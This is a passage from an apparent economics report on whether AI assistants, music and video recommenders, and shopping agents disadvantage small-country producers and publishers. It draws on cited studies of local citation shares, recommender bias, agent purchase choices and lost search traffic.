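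No assistant had the highest share of citations to local sites in every country. In Brazil, 51.7% of Gemini's citations went to .br sites, but in Spain only 16.6% went to .es sites. ChatGPT had the highest local share in Spain, at 24.8%, and in the United Kingdom, at 40.8%. AI Mode's local share ranged only from 22.6% to 27.5%, partly because between 19% and 45% of its citations went to Google and YouTube. Excluding those two, AI Mode had the highest local share in both the United Kingdom and Spain. Local shares were highest for questions about personal finance, home improvement and cars.

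Like Zha and Chang, Solis counted a site as local only if its address had a national ending, and she acknowledges that some local sites use .com or .org. That probably affects Spain more than Britain. El País, the most frequent source in Google News's Spanish edition, uses a .com address and would count as foreign. Spain's 24.0% is therefore best read as a minimum, and the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom may partly reflect which web addresses publishers choose.

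Many of the domestic citations also go to sites that don't sell goods. Governments, public services, universities and financial organisations made up 31% to 46% of ChatGPT's local citations, depending on the country. In Spain, that would leave about 13% to 17% of all ChatGPT's citations for other .es sites, including shops, manufacturers and newspapers.

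## Do music and video recommenders show less local work than people choose for themselves?

Some music recommenders suggest less local music than their listeners already play. Others suggest as much or more, and the result can reverse depending on the data, the length of the recommendation list or how researchers label an artist's nationality. The local share of listening has risen on Spotify and in several countries' charts. That share can rise even when recommenders suggest less local music than people already play, because most plays don't come from a recommender.

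### How pooled listening favours the largest group

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from other users' records and needs no information about the songs themselves. If people who play song A also tend to play song B, the system links the two and suggests B to someone who has played only A. Pooling listeners from many countries favours the largest group, because these links depend on shared listeners. The Swedish band in the earlier example, which no American plays, is linked only to songs that Swedes play. An American hit shares listeners with almost every other song, so it is a plausible suggestion for nearly anyone.

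Popular songs tend to get more than their share of recommendations. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that a model from the streaming service Deezer recommended common songs disproportionately often and many rarer songs not at all, with a Gini coefficient of 0.87 for recommendations. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) found that two other algorithms also favoured popular artists. Neither result is about nationality, and a small country's biggest star may be more popular than most American musicians, so the effect on local music has to be tested separately.

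### A measure of local bias

Music researchers can compare what a system recommends with what the same person already plays, a baseline rarely available for assistants. They subtract the local share of each user's plays from the local share of the tracks recommended to that user, then average the differences over all users. A negative average means that the recommender shows a smaller share of local music than people listen to.

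Suppose a service recommends ten tracks to each of two Swedes. One listens to 40% Swedish music and gets two Swedish tracks, a difference of −20 percentage points. The other listens to 10% Swedish music and gets one Swedish track, a difference of zero. The bias is the average of the two differences, −10 points. If the second listener had got three Swedish tracks, the bias would be zero, although neither listener would have got the mix they chose.

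The baseline comes from listening records, which include songs that a recommender had already suggested, so it only partly reflects what people choose for themselves. If those suggestions favored foreign music, the baseline does too, and the measure understates the bias.

### The first test: one algorithm cut local music and another raised it

In *Traces of Globalization in Online Music Consumption Patterns* (2022), Lesota, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues applied this idea to Last.fm, a website that records what its members play on any service. They used about 14.6 million plays by some 13,000 users from 2018 and 2019, and looked closely at 20 countries. American artists made 40% of the tracks and received 45% of the plays.

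The researchers trained two collaborative filters on listeners from all countries together and took each user's top ten recommendations. ItemKNN, the older method, scores a track by how much its listeners overlap with those of tracks the user has played. NeuMF, a neural network, learns a set of numbers for each user and each track and uses them to predict which tracks suit which users.

In every country except the United States, NeuMF recommended more American music and less domestic music than people played. About half of its recommendations to Germans were American, compared with about 40% of their listening. ItemKNN was less consistent. It recommended considerably more domestic music than people played in Japan, Turkey, Italy and Finland, and its average share of American music was close to the share people played.

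If recommenders in every country favoured local music, it could still hurt Swedish musicians, because so many of their listeners are abroad. In the Last.fm data, Swedes accounted for only 9.5% of plays of Swedish artists, while Finns accounted for 30.5% of plays of Finnish artists, though these figures depend on who uses Last.fm.

### The second test: different listeners, different answer

Last.fm's members are an unusual group, so *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (Matrosova, Louail and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the results hold for ordinary subscribers. It repeated the test on 30,000 randomly chosen Deezer users, 10,000 each from France, Germany and Brazil, using about four million streams from March 2019.

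Last.fm and Deezer users had very different tastes. The ten songs that French Last.fm users played most included Portishead's "Glory Box", Radiohead's "Karma Police" and other older British rock. The songs French Deezer users played most were mostly recent, and several were by French rappers. Brazilians on Deezer played 2.5 times as much local music as those on Last.fm.

With the original settings, the earlier result held on the Last.fm data. NeuMF recommended less local music than people played in all three countries, while ItemKNN recommended more in Germany and Brazil and slightly less in France. On the Deezer data, with the same settings, both algorithms recommended more local music than people played in all three countries.

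When Matrosova and colleagues instead trained the models separately on each country's Last.fm users, NeuMF's ten-track lists had too much local music in Germany, and ItemKNN's had too little in Brazil. In one case, NeuMF's lists had too little local music at up to 45 tracks and too much at 50 or more. Across 20 training runs with different random starting points and data splits, NeuMF's ten-track lists for France sometimes had too much local music and sometimes too little.

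This makes it hard to say whether a given algorithm is biased against local music in general. An audit that tests only one list length and one training run could reach either conclusion.

### Who counts as a French artist?

The result also depends on which country label each artist gets. Deezer records both an artist's country of origin and the country where the artist is mainly active, which can differ if, for example, a singer became famous abroad. MusicBrainz, a public music encyclopedia edited by volunteers, has its own labels. The table gives the local share of labelled Deezer streams as a percentage, with the local share of all Deezer streams in brackets.

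| Listeners | Country of activity | Country of origin | MusicBrainz |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 50 (38) | 34 (26) | 38 (29) |
| Germany | 40 (24) | 30 (18) | 33 (23) |
| Brazil | 48 (19) | 37 (13) | 38 (14) |

French listeners play 34% or 50% local music depending on which country label is used, though both labels cover about three quarters of their streams. The choice of label can also change whether a recommender appears to show too little local music. On the Deezer data, NeuMF recommended less local music to Germans than they chose for themselves when measured by country of activity, but more when measured by country of origin.

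Between 24% and 64% of streams have no label for the artist's country, and Brazil has the most gaps. Brazil has the lowest local share of the three countries if researchers keep those streams, but seems to listen to nearly as much local music as France, or more, if they drop them. Little-known artists are probably the least likely to have a label, so the measurement may leave out the musicians a biased recommender could hurt most. Labels can also be wrong, as in the published list of French Last.fm members' favourites, which marks the Norwegian band a-ha as Dutch.

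These labels don't describe the language or style of the music. David Guetta's English-language song "Say My Name" counts as French, while French-language songs by the Belgian singer Angèle count as foreign in France. The artist's country is the more useful label for studying who earns the money.

### What happens when recommendations feed back into the data?

Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, simulated the feedback loop described earlier, using about 12,000 Last.fm users and 100,000 tracks. In each round, they trained a model, had it recommend ten new tracks to each user, and added one of the ten to that user's history, slightly favoring tracks near the top of the list. They then trained the next round's model on the enlarged data. They ran 100 rounds for each of six models.

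The table shows the change by the end of the simulation, relative to the mix that users played before it. Local music was 18% of that mix, so NeuMF's 39.7% fall leaves it at about 11% of recommendations. An asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from zero.

| Model | How it chooses | Local share of recommendations | American share of recommendations | Local share of listening history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
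| Pop | most-played tracks, the same for everybody | −47.5% | +15.6% | −22.5% |
| NeuMF | neural network | −39.7% | +17.0% | −19.5% |
| MultiVAE | neural network that summarises each user's history | −21.2% | +7.5% | −10.5% |
| BPR | learns to rank pairs of tracks | −6.6% | +3.5% | −7.0% |
| LightGCN | follows links between users and tracks | −3.5%* | +0.5%* | −3.6%* |
| ItemKNN | similarity to tracks already played | +0.4%* | +4.8% | +2.1%* |

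NeuMF ended up recommending almost as little local music as a plain popularity chart, but it was also the least accurate of the five personalised models at the start. It scored 0.08 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, while ItemKNN, the most accurate, scored 0.26. At least on this data, a service that chose its model for accuracy would have had no reason to pick NeuMF, the model with the largest bias.

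The paper's abstract names Finland as an example of the countries most affected, but its detailed results support this only in part. With NeuMF, the local share of Finns' listening histories fell by 35%, compared with 67% in Japan, 57% in Italy, 49% in Russia, 47% in Poland, 40% in Norway and 31% in Sweden. Finland ranks third, behind Japan and Italy, on how far the whole mix of local, American and other music moved from its starting point. With ItemKNN, the Finnish local share rose by 16%, though that could be chance. Some of these groups are small (101 Japanese users, for example), so the exact order means little. The clearer result is that NeuMF cut the local share by at least 23% in every country studied except the United States and Britain.

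For most models, tracks from countries other than the US gradually replaced local ones. Lesota and colleagues suggest that local music lost ground because its share was small to begin with. A Finnish band may therefore lose listeners at home to a British or German one, and a count of American songs would miss that loss.

ItemKNN preserved the average local share but changed individual users' mixes the most, much as the errors for the two Swedes cancel out in the example above. One proposed remedy is to match the country mix for each listener.

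The simulated listeners accepted one recommendation per round and never searched for a song or replayed an old favourite. By the end of the simulation, recommended tracks made up about a third of the average listening history. Real users may rely on recommendations much less, which would weaken the feedback loop.

### Evidence from streaming services

For the European Commission's 2026 study of how people find cultural works online, researchers gave lists of artists to a popular music service's official recommendation tool and counted the local songs it returned. When the lists contained no local artists, the local share of the songs was close to 0% in every country analysed, according to Side-Line's *Is Europe's music being erased on streaming platforms like Spotify?* Adding local artists raised that share, but in some small countries that have the same language as a bigger market, it stayed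 well below the proportion of local artists in the lists.

This fits the earlier example of the Swede who has played only international hits and whose listening history looks much like an American's. Few people listen to no local music, so the zero result doesn't reflect an ordinary user's experience. Clarke, Vroonhof and colleagues (2026), in *Study on the discoverability of diverse European cultural content*, conclude more cautiously that recommenders can capture some local taste when a listener already plays national music. People who have just joined a service, and newcomers to a country who don't yet know its musicians, get the least help.

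Local work may also have less protection in countries that share a language with the United States. *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* (Malik and Morrow, 2026) examined 5,000 Spotify playlists, some made by algorithms and some by editors, in seven English-speaking countries. In all seven, the algorithmic playlists were very similar to the American ones and drew on a quarter as many different tracks as the editors' playlists. The algorithms favoured established artists, who made 77% of the American tracks in the sample but 22% of the Australian ones.

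Malik and Morrow didn't compare the playlists with what Australians choose for themselves, so their results show similarity to American lists, not bias by the measure above. They were checking a claim by Will Page, Spotify's former chief economist, that streaming algorithms were "killing" Australian music. Page had found 30% fewer Australian artists among the 10,000 most-streamed in Australia in 2024 than in 2021. Malik and Morrow found no evidence that AI was killing Australian music, but they did find that it made breaking through harder for new acts.

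The most direct comparison with people's own choices comes from France. In *A geographical bias in a music streaming market*, Lumeau, Moreau and colleagues (2024) analysed about 15 million streams by 5,500 French subscribers to a large European service in 2019. The records showed whether each stream came from an algorithmic recommendation, a playlist made by the service or a record label, or the listener's own choice, so the researchers could compare how often the service promoted each song with how often people chose it themselves.

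American songs got more of their streams from algorithmic recommendations, relative to listeners' own choices, than French songs did. The difference was largest for American songs at least ten years old. Playlists showed no such difference, although Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel had earlier found that Spotify's major playlists favoured American music. A preference for old American songs can't easily explain the result, because listeners who preferred them would also look for them on their own. Lumeau and colleagues don't claim that the service intended this result.

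They also compared streams with paid downloads in France in 2017. Among the biggest hits, the medium made no difference to the French and American shares, and French music led in both. Outside the hits, streaming favoured American songs. An old American song's market share was 34% higher in streams than in downloads, relative to a French song. Part of that may be because a download counts only once, while a stream counts every time someone plays the song. Old favourites that people replay for years therefore do better in streams even without a recommender.

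### Language models asked for the best musicians

An assistant can recommend music without any listening history. Kruspe (2025), in *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT-4 and Mixtral, a French model, to name the "Top 100" bands, singers, solo musicians, instrumentalists and composers and give each one's country. Western countries, above all the United States, dominated the lists, and Asian and African musicians were almost absent.

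Changing the language helped much less than it did for accounting software. Spanish questions brought slightly more musicians from Spain and South America, and Chinese questions did little for China. A request for a "Top 100" may imply worldwide fame in any language. Kruspe also notes that users may expect the kind of list the models gave. The test has no record of what users play, so it can't show that the models recommend less local music than users would choose.

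### Listening to local music has grown

*Local Trends in Global Music Streaming* (Way, Garcia-Gathright and Cramer, 2020) analysed more than three trillion Spotify streams and found that listeners' preference for local artists grew between 2014 and 2019, after allowing for the size of countries' economies, distance and shared language. If recommenders had been pushing foreign music strongly enough to decide what people hear, the local share of streaming should have fallen instead.

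Later subscribers tend to play more local music than early ones, so the local share could rise just because more people had joined. Way and colleagues therefore limited the main analysis to countries where Spotify had launched before 2014 and checked each year's new subscribers separately. The trend persisted. All three researchers worked for Spotify, which has an interest in the finding, but few outsiders could have obtained the data.

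Charts show something similar. Page and Chris Dalla Riva compared the ten biggest songs of 2012, 2017 and 2022 in ten European countries and found that domestic artists became more common as streaming grew, according to Can't Get Much Higher's *Your Next Favorite Artist Will Be Your Neighbor*. *'Glocalisation' of Music Streaming within and across Europe* (Page and Dalla Riva, 2023) notes that British artists had all of Britain's top ten in 2022. In 2023, local artists got more than 80% of top-ten streams in Germany, France and Italy, and more than half in Sweden and Poland, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Europe's music tastes becoming more local*.

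In a 2024 update, *Big European countries are the winners in the latest music 'glocalisation' trends*, Page and Dalla Riva found that the gains were largest in large countries. A top ten is also a very small sample of what people play. In the broader charts that Clarke and colleagues studied, domestic artists had 24% of the songs and artists from other EU countries had 14%.

Local music's share was rising before streaming. Lumeau and colleagues report that Ferreira and Waldfogel studied weekly charts in 22 countries from 1960 to 2007 and found that the local share rose from 50% in the 1980s to 70% in 2007. A later study by Waldfogel and co-authors found that local music did less well on Spotify than in physical sales or downloads, although American music did not particularly gain. So local music may have grown overall while doing worse on Spotify than elsewhere.

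### Video: less American, but not always more local

The available figures for video mostly measure total viewing, not the separate effect of recommenders. The American share of viewing time on Netflix, Disney+ and Prime Video in 19 countries outside the United States fell from 52% at the start of 2020 to 45% by mid-2025, according to the research firm Digital i (2025).

Local producers don't necessarily gain when the American share falls. TheWrap's *Americans Are Watching Fewer American Shows*, which uses demand estimates from Parrot Analytics, reports that the American share of demand for series fell in 78% of countries between 2022 and 2025. The local share rose in only 41% of countries and fell in more than half. Shows from third countries made the clearest gains, much as third-country songs did in the feedback simulation.

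The local share of viewing varies widely between countries. In 2025, local productions made up 63.9% of Netflix viewing time in South Korea and 57.0% in Japan, but only 3.6% in Australia, according to Digital i. Language may explain part of the gap. So may supply, because viewers can't choose a local series that the service doesn't carry. In a 2018 study, Aguiar and Waldfogel found that Netflix makes works from a wide range of countries available in many others, though American titles dominated its catalogues in small markets. Netflix also pays for local work. For *In pursuit of authenticity*, Chalaby (2026) interviewed British television executives and found that the need to serve local audiences largely shapes what Netflix commissions in Britain.

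A title's ownership can matter as much as its nationality. Leung, Qi and Strumpf found in *Dissecting Netflix's Self-Preferencing* that Netflix's own series were significantly more likely to appear in its US Top 10 than comparable titles from other producers. If the same happens elsewhere, a Danish series that Netflix commissioned might gain from Netflix's ranking, while one it licensed from a Danish broadcaster might lose.

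### How the algorithm and the audience can move in opposite directions

Algorithmic recommendations produced 19.1% of streams among the French subscribers. Suppose 30% of the music people there choose for themselves is local, compared with 20% of what the algorithm gives them. Local music then makes up about 28% of all their listening, and the algorithm's bias is −10 points. Now suppose that a few years later the country has more good local rap, and the local share of people's own choices rises to 36% while the algorithm's stays at 20%. The local share of all listening rises to about 33%, although the algorithm's bias has grown to −16 points.

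Without that bias, the total would have been 36%, so local musicians lose about 3 percentage points of all listening, or one in twelve of the plays they would otherwise have had. A recommender can therefore be biased against local music even when the local share is rising. The loss would be larger on a service where recommendations account for more of the listening. Spotify's chief executive said in 2018 that its algorithms and editors together directly produced over 30% of listening.

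The calculation also assumes that recommendations don't affect what people later choose for themselves. If a listener discovers an old American song through a recommendation and then searches for it every week, those later plays count as the listener's own choice, so the calculation understates the cost.

Small acts can lose even when the total for their country's music rises, because a few domestic stars can raise it. In France, streaming favoured American music among songs outside the charts, which made up 69% of the market. French radio stations must meet a quota for local music, but streaming services have none.

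## How much could small-country producers lose in sales and income?

A firm that assistants rarely recommend can lose at most the sales it would have made to people who rely on assistants. How much of those sales it loses depends on how much smaller its market share is among those people than among other buyers.

### A simple model of lost sales

Let a be the share of buyers who rely on an assistant, s the firm's share of sales among everyone else, and q its share among the assistant's users. Its overall share of the market is then:

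(1 − a) × s + a × q

A hypothetical firm has 30% of its home market. If a fifth of buyers start to rely on assistants, and the firm gets only 10% of those buyers' purchases, its share falls to 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26. The firm loses 4 percentage points of market share, or about 13% of its sales.

The percentage loss simplifies to a × (1 − q/s), so it depends on the ratio of q to s and not on the firm's size. An exporter with 2% of a foreign market also loses 13% if its share among assistant users falls by two thirds. But a brand that small is more likely than a larger one to drop off a five-name list, which would make q zero and cut its share from 2% to 1.6%. People following the foreign market would probably not notice a change of 0.4 points, even though the exporter would have lost a fifth of its sales there.

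The share q measures purchases, which can differ a lot from recommendations. If an assistant never names the firm with a 30% share, q is 10% only if two thirds of users buy from the assistant's list and the rest buy what they would have bought anyway. If one third buy from the list, q is 20% and the firm loses about 7% of its sales instead of 13%.

The model also assumes that assistant users would otherwise have bought the same things as everyone else. If these users are mostly young people who already preferred foreign brands, the model overestimates the sales that local producers lose because of the assistant.

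### When a modest loss closes a firm

The shoemaker described earlier has €1 million a year in fixed costs, earns €40 a pair, and sells 18,000 pairs in Sweden and 12,000 abroad. Suppose that in Sweden its share among assistant users is two thirds lower than among other buyers, and that abroad its share among assistant users is zero. The table shows what happens as more buyers rely on assistants.

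| Buyers relying on an assistant | Pairs sold | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30,000 | €200,000 |
| 1% | 29,760 | €190,400 |
| 5% | 28,800 | €152,000 |
| 10% | 27,600 | €104,000 |
| 20% | 25,200 | €8,000 |
| 25% | 24,000 | −€40,000 |

The shoemaker starts to lose money when just under 21% of buyers rely on assistants. It probably wouldn't close that year, because it has already paid for the current designs and moulds and still earns €40 on each pair. It would close, or cut its range, when it next had to pay for new designs.

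The rivals that pick up these sales gain proportionally much less than the shoemaker loses. At 20% reliance, the shoemaker sells 4,800 fewer pairs. If all of those sales went to the large rival from the earlier example, which sells two million pairs and makes a €60 million profit a year, the rival's profit would rise by €192,000, or 0.3%. Losing the same amount would cut the shoemaker's profit by 96%.

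### How many buyers rely on assistants?

Surveys taken in autumn 2026 differ widely on how many people use or plan to use AI for shopping. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them. *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (EMARKETER, 2026) cites a survey by the firm Impact in which 69% of American consumers planned to use AI while shopping over the holidays. *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (KPRC AM 950, 2026) cites a YouGov survey that put the figure at 34% of holiday shoppers, though it asked only about Black Friday and Cyber Monday.

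These figures all probably overstate a. In the Impact survey, the most common planned uses of AI were finding deals, comparing prices and summarising promotions. A shopper who has already chosen Nike and asks an assistant for the cheapest pair counts as an AI user in the survey, but the assistant did not influence the choice of brand.

The estimate from web traffic is much lower. Wahba cites an analysis by the consulting firm Bain, which found that AI assistants account for less than 1% of visits to retailers' websites. This probably underestimates a, because it misses retailers' own assistants and people who ask ChatGPT for advice and then go to a shop or type in its web address. Wahba also cites a report by Kearney, another consulting firm, that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion of extra sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's business.

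If a is around 1% or 2%, the shoemaker has so far lost less than 2% of its sales, but that loss could grow quickly. Visits to American retail sites from AI services rose by 393%, or almost fivefold, in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Another year of such growth would raise a 1% share to nearly 5%, and the shoemaker's profit would then be about a quarter lower than without assistants.

Enough people already use AI for this to happen. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 51% of people in six countries used AI systems such as ChatGPT every week, based on a survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. About 20% had used them for advice in the past week. Only 14% had used an AI agent for a real task in the past week, and 67% had not used one at all. The full survey, in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*,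 covers nine countries, including Denmark, Finland and Norway.

### How far does a recommendation move a person's choice?

Most shoppers still check an assistant's recommendations before they buy, especially for expensive or health-related products, according to *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026). This helps a small producer only if the check turns up its name. For example, a runner can read reviews of all five shoes an assistant recommends and still not learn of a Swedish shoe that it left out.

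The New Music Friday results showed that position affects which songs people play, and Raluca Ursu's 2018 study found experimental evidence that the order of results changes which products online shoppers look at and buy. Neither gives a value for q, because an assistant's list is shorter than a page of search results and usually includes reasons for its recommendations.

### What shopping agents buy when they choose alone

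The effect is easier to measure when an AI agent makes the whole decision. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a mock online shop. For each of eight kinds of product, from staplers to washing machines, they showed eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. The agent was given a picture of the page, told to choose something that would suit a typical person, and put one product in the basket. They repeated this 1,000 times for each kind of product, shuffling the positions each time. Their main results are for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

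For some products, nearly all the purchases went to a few listings. No model ever bought the Arrow or Amazon Basics staplers, so even a brand owned by one of the world's best-known retailers isn't guaranteed sales. Claude bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of its fitness-watch trials, while the other two models bought it in about 25%. If every shopper delegated to an agent, a firm's market share could depend on which assistant its customers used.

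To see what drove the choices, the researchers ran 500 more scenarios for each kind of product, randomly changing the positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. They then fitted a standard choice model, which gives each product a score U by adding up the effects of these features. In the model, the chance of choosing a product is e^U for that product divided by the sum of e^U over all eight.

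A product's position on the page strongly affected how often the agents chose it. With eight identical products, an agent that ignored position would choose each one 12.5% of the time. The published estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the product in the top left corner about 37% of the time, Gemini 13% and Claude 11%. Claude favored the middle of the top row, where it chose a product about five times as often as in the bottom right corner. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first raised its chance of being chosen as much as halving its price.

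Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect remained when they saw a plain text list instead of the page. The preferred position can also change without warning. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales moved between products that had not changed.

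Small-country producers are more exposed to another of these effects, the number of reviews. Suppose two shoes are identical except that one has 2,000 reviews and the other has 200, because it sells mainly in a country with a tenth of the customers. By the published estimates, Claude would buy the first shoe 2.6 times as often as the second, Gemini 3.2 times and GPT-4.1 5.5 times. Applying the estimates to a gap that large is an extrapolation. Some caution about the second shoe can also be fair, since an average rating from 200 people is less certain. Still, the agents would favour the product from the larger market even with no information about where either was made.

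A better rating can make up for this. Adding 0.1 of a star to a product's rating increased its chance of being selected from 10% to between 15% and 20%. Rewriting its description also helped in some cases, increasing that chance by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the monetary value of a seller's claims. They showed AI models pairs of headphones or coffee machines that matched on price, rating and specifications, added one sentence to one product in each pair, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. For each of six kinds of sentence, the models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to reduce that to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

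Some of the sentences tested would be hard for a small producer to use honestly. One described the product as the number one best-seller, "chosen by over 100,000 customers". A shoemaker that sells 30,000 pairs a year would need several years to reach 100,000 customers, and might never be the number one best-seller.

Neither experiment sorted its products by the seller's country, and the shopper surveys and traffic figures don't break sales down that way either. These sources therefore don't measure the central economic claim, that AI intermediaries reduce small-country producers' income. The model calculates how large the loss could be for given values of a, s and q, but none of these studies tracked a Swedish or Estonian firm's sales before and after its customers began to use assistants.

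### What AI answers do to publishers' visits

The evidence on lost visits is much better for publishers than for shops, because researchers can observe clicks. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. The gap between 8% and 15% remained after the researchers allowed for the length and type of the question and for differences between users, but an observational study can't prove that the Overviews caused it.

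According to Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, two randomised experiments since then found that Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appear. By mid-2026, Overviews appeared on about 40% of American searches. If those searches would otherwise have produced as many clicks each as other searches, websites lost about 16% of their clicks from Google in the United States.

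A hypothetical newspaper that gets 40% of its visits from Google would then lose 6.4% of all its visits. If it spends €5 million a year and takes in €5.25 million, half of it from advertising that rises and falls in proportion to visits, it would lose €168,000 in revenue. Its profit would fall by about two thirds, from €250,000 to €82,000.

Some sites lost less. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions during 2024, when Google showed Overviews by default in the United States but not in Germany or France. Visits from search engines fell about 5% more for the English articles. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the fall among American readers was probably larger, perhaps 12% to 14% if they account for the whole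 difference. Wikipedia is also one of the sources Google cites most often, so small newspapers may lose more.

Publishers are losing readers for reasons besides AI answers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) separated visits to news sites through search engines from direct visits. Both fell after Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, and AI answers in search results can't easily explain the fall in direct visits.

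Assistants send even fewer readers to other sites than search engines do. Liu cites a study in which 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) asked people in 27 countries how often they click through to the original news source. Across those countries, 4% said they always or often do so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines. The chatbot figure was 1% in the United Kingdom, 3% in Spain, 4% in Argentina and 8% in South Korea. Much of the gap between chatbots and search engines exists because few people get news from chatbots, and only 1% of respondents across the wider survey called them their main source. The click-through figures are respondents' own estimates, and they don't show whether the sites people visited were domestic.

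Most of a publisher's loss from AI answers would happen without any home-market bias. If an AI answer cuts clicks by 40% and the remaining clicks are split among countries as before, domestic outlets lose 40%. If the domestic share of those clicks also falls by 9%, as the domestic share of listed outlets did for local users of GPT-4o mini in Latin America, they lose about 45%. With Perplexity's 28% fall, they lose about 57%. These estimates are rough because they combine results from different systems and assume that clicks follow the list of sources. They suggest that a rule guaranteeing domestic outlets their old share of citations would leave most of the loss in place.

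Small websites may suffer more than large ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2025 study by Padilla and colleagues, which found that people who had taken up AI assistants browsed smaller websites less. By contrast, Google's AI Overviews increased the number of comments on Reddit, an American discussion site that Google often cites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports two severe cases. The music site Stereogum blamed Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D shut down after its traffic fell by 90%. Neither case shows what a typical small site lost.

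Since August 31, 2026, publishers worldwide have been able to keep their pages out of Google's AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary search results. Google introduced this option after an order from the British competition authority. Liu found that almost nobody used it. A week later, Google was still citing more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that already blocked AI companies from collecting their text. Liu suggests that a site that opted out would lose its few remaining clicks and a competitor would take its place. A Danish newspaper that opted out alone would face the same losses, and readers would still get an answer.

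### Which losses are transfers?

A lost sale hurts the producer, but it doesn't always make the world poorer. If 4,800 runners buy an American shoe instead of a Swedish one and like it just as much, €192,000 of profit moves from the Swedish firm to the American one. Sweden's income falls and America's rises. Sweden's income wouldn't have fallen if the sales had moved to another Swedish shoemaker. Workers can lose as well as owners, but only to the extent that they can't find equally good jobs elsewhere.

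Buyers lose when the assistant steers them to something that suits them less well. Suppose half of those 4,800 runners would have valued the Swedish shoe €10 more than the one they bought, at the same price. Together they lose €24,000, which averages €5 across all 4,800 runners and is an eighth of what the shoemaker loses. If the assistant also saved each runner an hour of reading reviews, the buyers as a group could be better off even though the shoemaker is much worse off, so how much people like their assistants is a poor guide to what producers lose.

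Some evidence suggests that AI agents choose badly, though it doesn't concern the seller's country. Visa had 22 agents make 15 shopping trips each, for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to Wahba. Allouah and colleagues gave agents eight listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 of a star higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated one 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 15% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. A small producer with a slightly better product would sometimes lose the sale to a worse one, and the buyer would be worse off too.

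Buyers lose most when a producer closes, because the closure also affects people who never used an assistant. At 25% reliance, the shoemaker still sells 24,000 pairs a year but loses €40,000. If each remaining customer values the shoe €15 more than the next best one, the shoemaker's closure costs them €360,000 a year, nine times its annual loss. The shoemaker charges everyone the same price and can't tell who would pay more, so it may not be able to collect enough of that value to survive. A country with many small producers near their break-even point could therefore lose more variety than one would expect from the fall in their sales.

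A small domestic market makes this worse, for the reasons behind the home-market effect. The loss of variety is also shared unequally, since an American runner who has never heard of the Swedish shoe won't miss it.

News is the hardest product to replace, because foreign outlets rarely cover what a local one did. If a newspaper in a language of two million speakers closes, its readers can get world news elsewhere, but there may be nobody left to report on the town council. If councillors behave worse without that scrutiny, people who never read the paper also lose. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn that lower traffic could weaken publishers' incentive to produce the material AI answers draw on. In a small country, that would leave assistants with fewer local pages to learn from and cite, and could tilt their answers further toward larger countries.

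## Can the same systems help small-country producers sell more?

AI can also bring small-country producers customers they couldn't reach before. It can make selling abroad cheaper by translating listings and answering foreign customers, and it might suggest a good but unknown product to a buyer who would not otherwise have found it. Researchers have good measurements of the gains from cheaper selling, though mostly for sellers in large countries. There is much less evidence that assistants help buyers discover unknown producers.

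### Distance matters less online

Countries trade less with each other the farther apart they are, partly because buyers struggle to find and judge a distant seller. *There Goes Gravity* (Lendle, Olarreaga and colleagues, 2016) compared sales on eBay with total trade among the same 61 countries in the same kinds of goods. The effect of distance was on average 65% smaller on eBay. If doubling the distance halves ordinary trade, a common rule of thumb, it would cut eBay trade by about 22%.

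Lendle and colleagues attribute the difference to lower search costs. One of them notes on a World Bank blog that exporters on such platforms no longer need phone calls, faxes and trade fairs to find foreign buyers. eBay's advantage was larger for products that differ a lot between sellers, and for countries that speak different languages. A Swedish running shoe sold to people who can't read Swedish fits both descriptions, so its maker should be among the firms that gain most.

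This result may not hold for assistants, because they list so few products that a shoemaker could be easy to buy from and still not appear. Easier search also helps Swedish runners find foreign shoes.

### What better translation did on eBay

A seller who writes in English can reach buyers in many countries without a translator, while one who writes only in Estonian can reach about a million people. Machine translation should therefore be worth most to sellers in small languages.

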